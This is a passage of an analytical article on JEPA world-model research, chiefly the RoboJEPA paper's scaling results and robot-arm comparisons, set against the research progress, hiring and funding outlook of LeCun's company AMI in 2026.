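In October's other major JEPA paper, *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained world models with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters, including the largest JEPA predictor so far. French Tech Journal treats RoboJEPA as AMI's work, but the paper's title page credits Meta's FAIR laboratory and three academic institutions in Montreal, and doesn't mention AMI.

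RoboJEPA is therefore evidence about JEPA, but not about what AMI's investors have paid for. It also shows that Meta is still a serious competitor in LeCun's field. The team said it was releasing its trained models and code, which will help AMI and every other company working on JEPA. Mahmoud Assran, one of the paper's senior authors, has joined AMI in Montreal.

The team combined 23 public datasets containing about 15,000 hours of video from 12 types of robot. It used an existing Meta model to turn each image into a summary and trained only the part that predicts the next summary. It then measured the predictor's error over nine steps in places that were not in the training data.

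The error fell in a regular way as the team used more computing, which the team described with the formula *L*(*C*) = *E* + *A* × *C*^(α − γ ln *C*). *L* is the error, *C* is the number of calculations used in training, and *E* is the error that no amount of computing would remove. The team estimated the constants *A*, *α* and *γ* from its results. Using models with up to 2 billion parameters, it predicted the errors of the 4-billion and 8-billion models on real robot data to within about 0.0006. A simpler formula common in AI research was off by 0.0020.

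A company that can predict the benefit of a larger model takes less risk in paying to train one. But the formula also shows that the benefit is shrinking. On the real robot data, increasing the computing tenfold, from 10^21 to 10^22 calculations, lowers the error from roughly 0.26 to 0.23. Another tenfold increase lowers it only to about 0.22, which is close to the formula's minimum. The largest models were already near that point, and the researchers conclude that more varied robot data would probably help more than extra parameters. AMI has the money for large models, but the shortage of data makes its search for industrial partners more urgent.

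Unlike H-JEPA, RoboJEPA controlled a real robot arm. The team showed it a picture of the desired result, and it searched for movements that would produce that result. For comparison, they also ran two models from Physical Intelligence, π0-FAST and π0.5, which take written instructions and choose movements directly.

| Task | RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | π0-FAST | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp an object | 67% | 22% | 5% |
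| Lift it | 50% | 12% | 0% |
| Pick it up and place it elsewhere | 27% | 40% | 53% |

RoboJEPA did much better on the first two tasks, but Physical Intelligence's models did better on the hardest one, which is the closest to useful work. Zholus and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison. The models received different kinds of goals, and they suspect that π0.5 did badly at lifting because the word "lift" was rare in its training data. π0.5 was also about a year and a half old by then.

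RoboJEPA has practical limits too. Someone had to set up the scene and photograph the desired result before the robot could start. Planning took several seconds even with multiple processors, which is too slow for many machines. The team didn't test a generative world model on the same robot, so the experiment can't settle the argument between LeCun and Nvidia either.

### Other research since March

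Before H-JEPA, preprints from LeCun's circle in late May had also given mixed results. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) describes them as support for JEPA's aim of predicting summaries, but also as evidence that current models are brittle. H-JEPA's failure on real robot video without an extra training objective is consistent with that brittleness.

Another paper from October tried to explain such failures. According to French Tech Journal, it argues that a JEPA trained only to predict the next step can lose information needed to control a robot, and that training it to identify the action taken as well can fix this. H-JEPA's researchers had used the same remedy.

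JEPA research has also spread beyond robots. Randall Balestriero, who co-wrote H-JEPA, applied similar ideas to financial markets, and another paper tested existing JEPA models on self-driving. French Tech Journal sees this as a deliberate expansion by AMI. But AMI may not have planned it, since academics often try a method on new problems, and a paper on financial data doesn't mean that AMI plans to sell trading software.

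### LLMs kept improving

LLM-based systems advanced quickly during 2026, solving famous open problems in mathematics and often completing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AMI had claimed in its investor presentation that LLMs "can't really reason", which now looks wrong. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported that LeCun was still calling LLMs a dead end in July. However, a system can prove a theorem without being able to predict how a robot's grip will slip or how a chemical plant will respond to a closed valve, so progress in mathematics and coding doesn't refute the narrower claim about physical data. Only results from robots and industrial machines can test that claim, ideally with JEPA, generative world models and robot models built on LLM technology all given the same job.

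### AMI's business in December 2026

LeCun said in March that AMI would spend its first year on research and development, so the company is not behind schedule. Its lack of a new round isn't a concern yet either. If AMI spent $250 million a year, an illustrative figure, its $1.03 billion would last about four years.

Some rivals have moved faster commercially. World Labs launched a product before finding a buyer. Ineffable is also a research laboratory without revenue. In June it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, and it will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. But that deal makes Ineffable a customer and doesn't show that anyone wants to buy what it makes.

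Outside its papers, AMI has made its clearest progress in hiring. It hired Assran, who had worked on V-JEPA 2 before RoboJEPA and so knows the method's strengths and weaknesses unusually well. His joining is a better sign for the research than another famous investor would be, though his pay and shares are not public.

French Tech Journal also noticed that Chloe Giraut-Pierron had changed her job title to vice-president of finance, and wondered whether a new funding round would follow. She had worked at AMI since November 2025, so the new title is weak evidence of another round.
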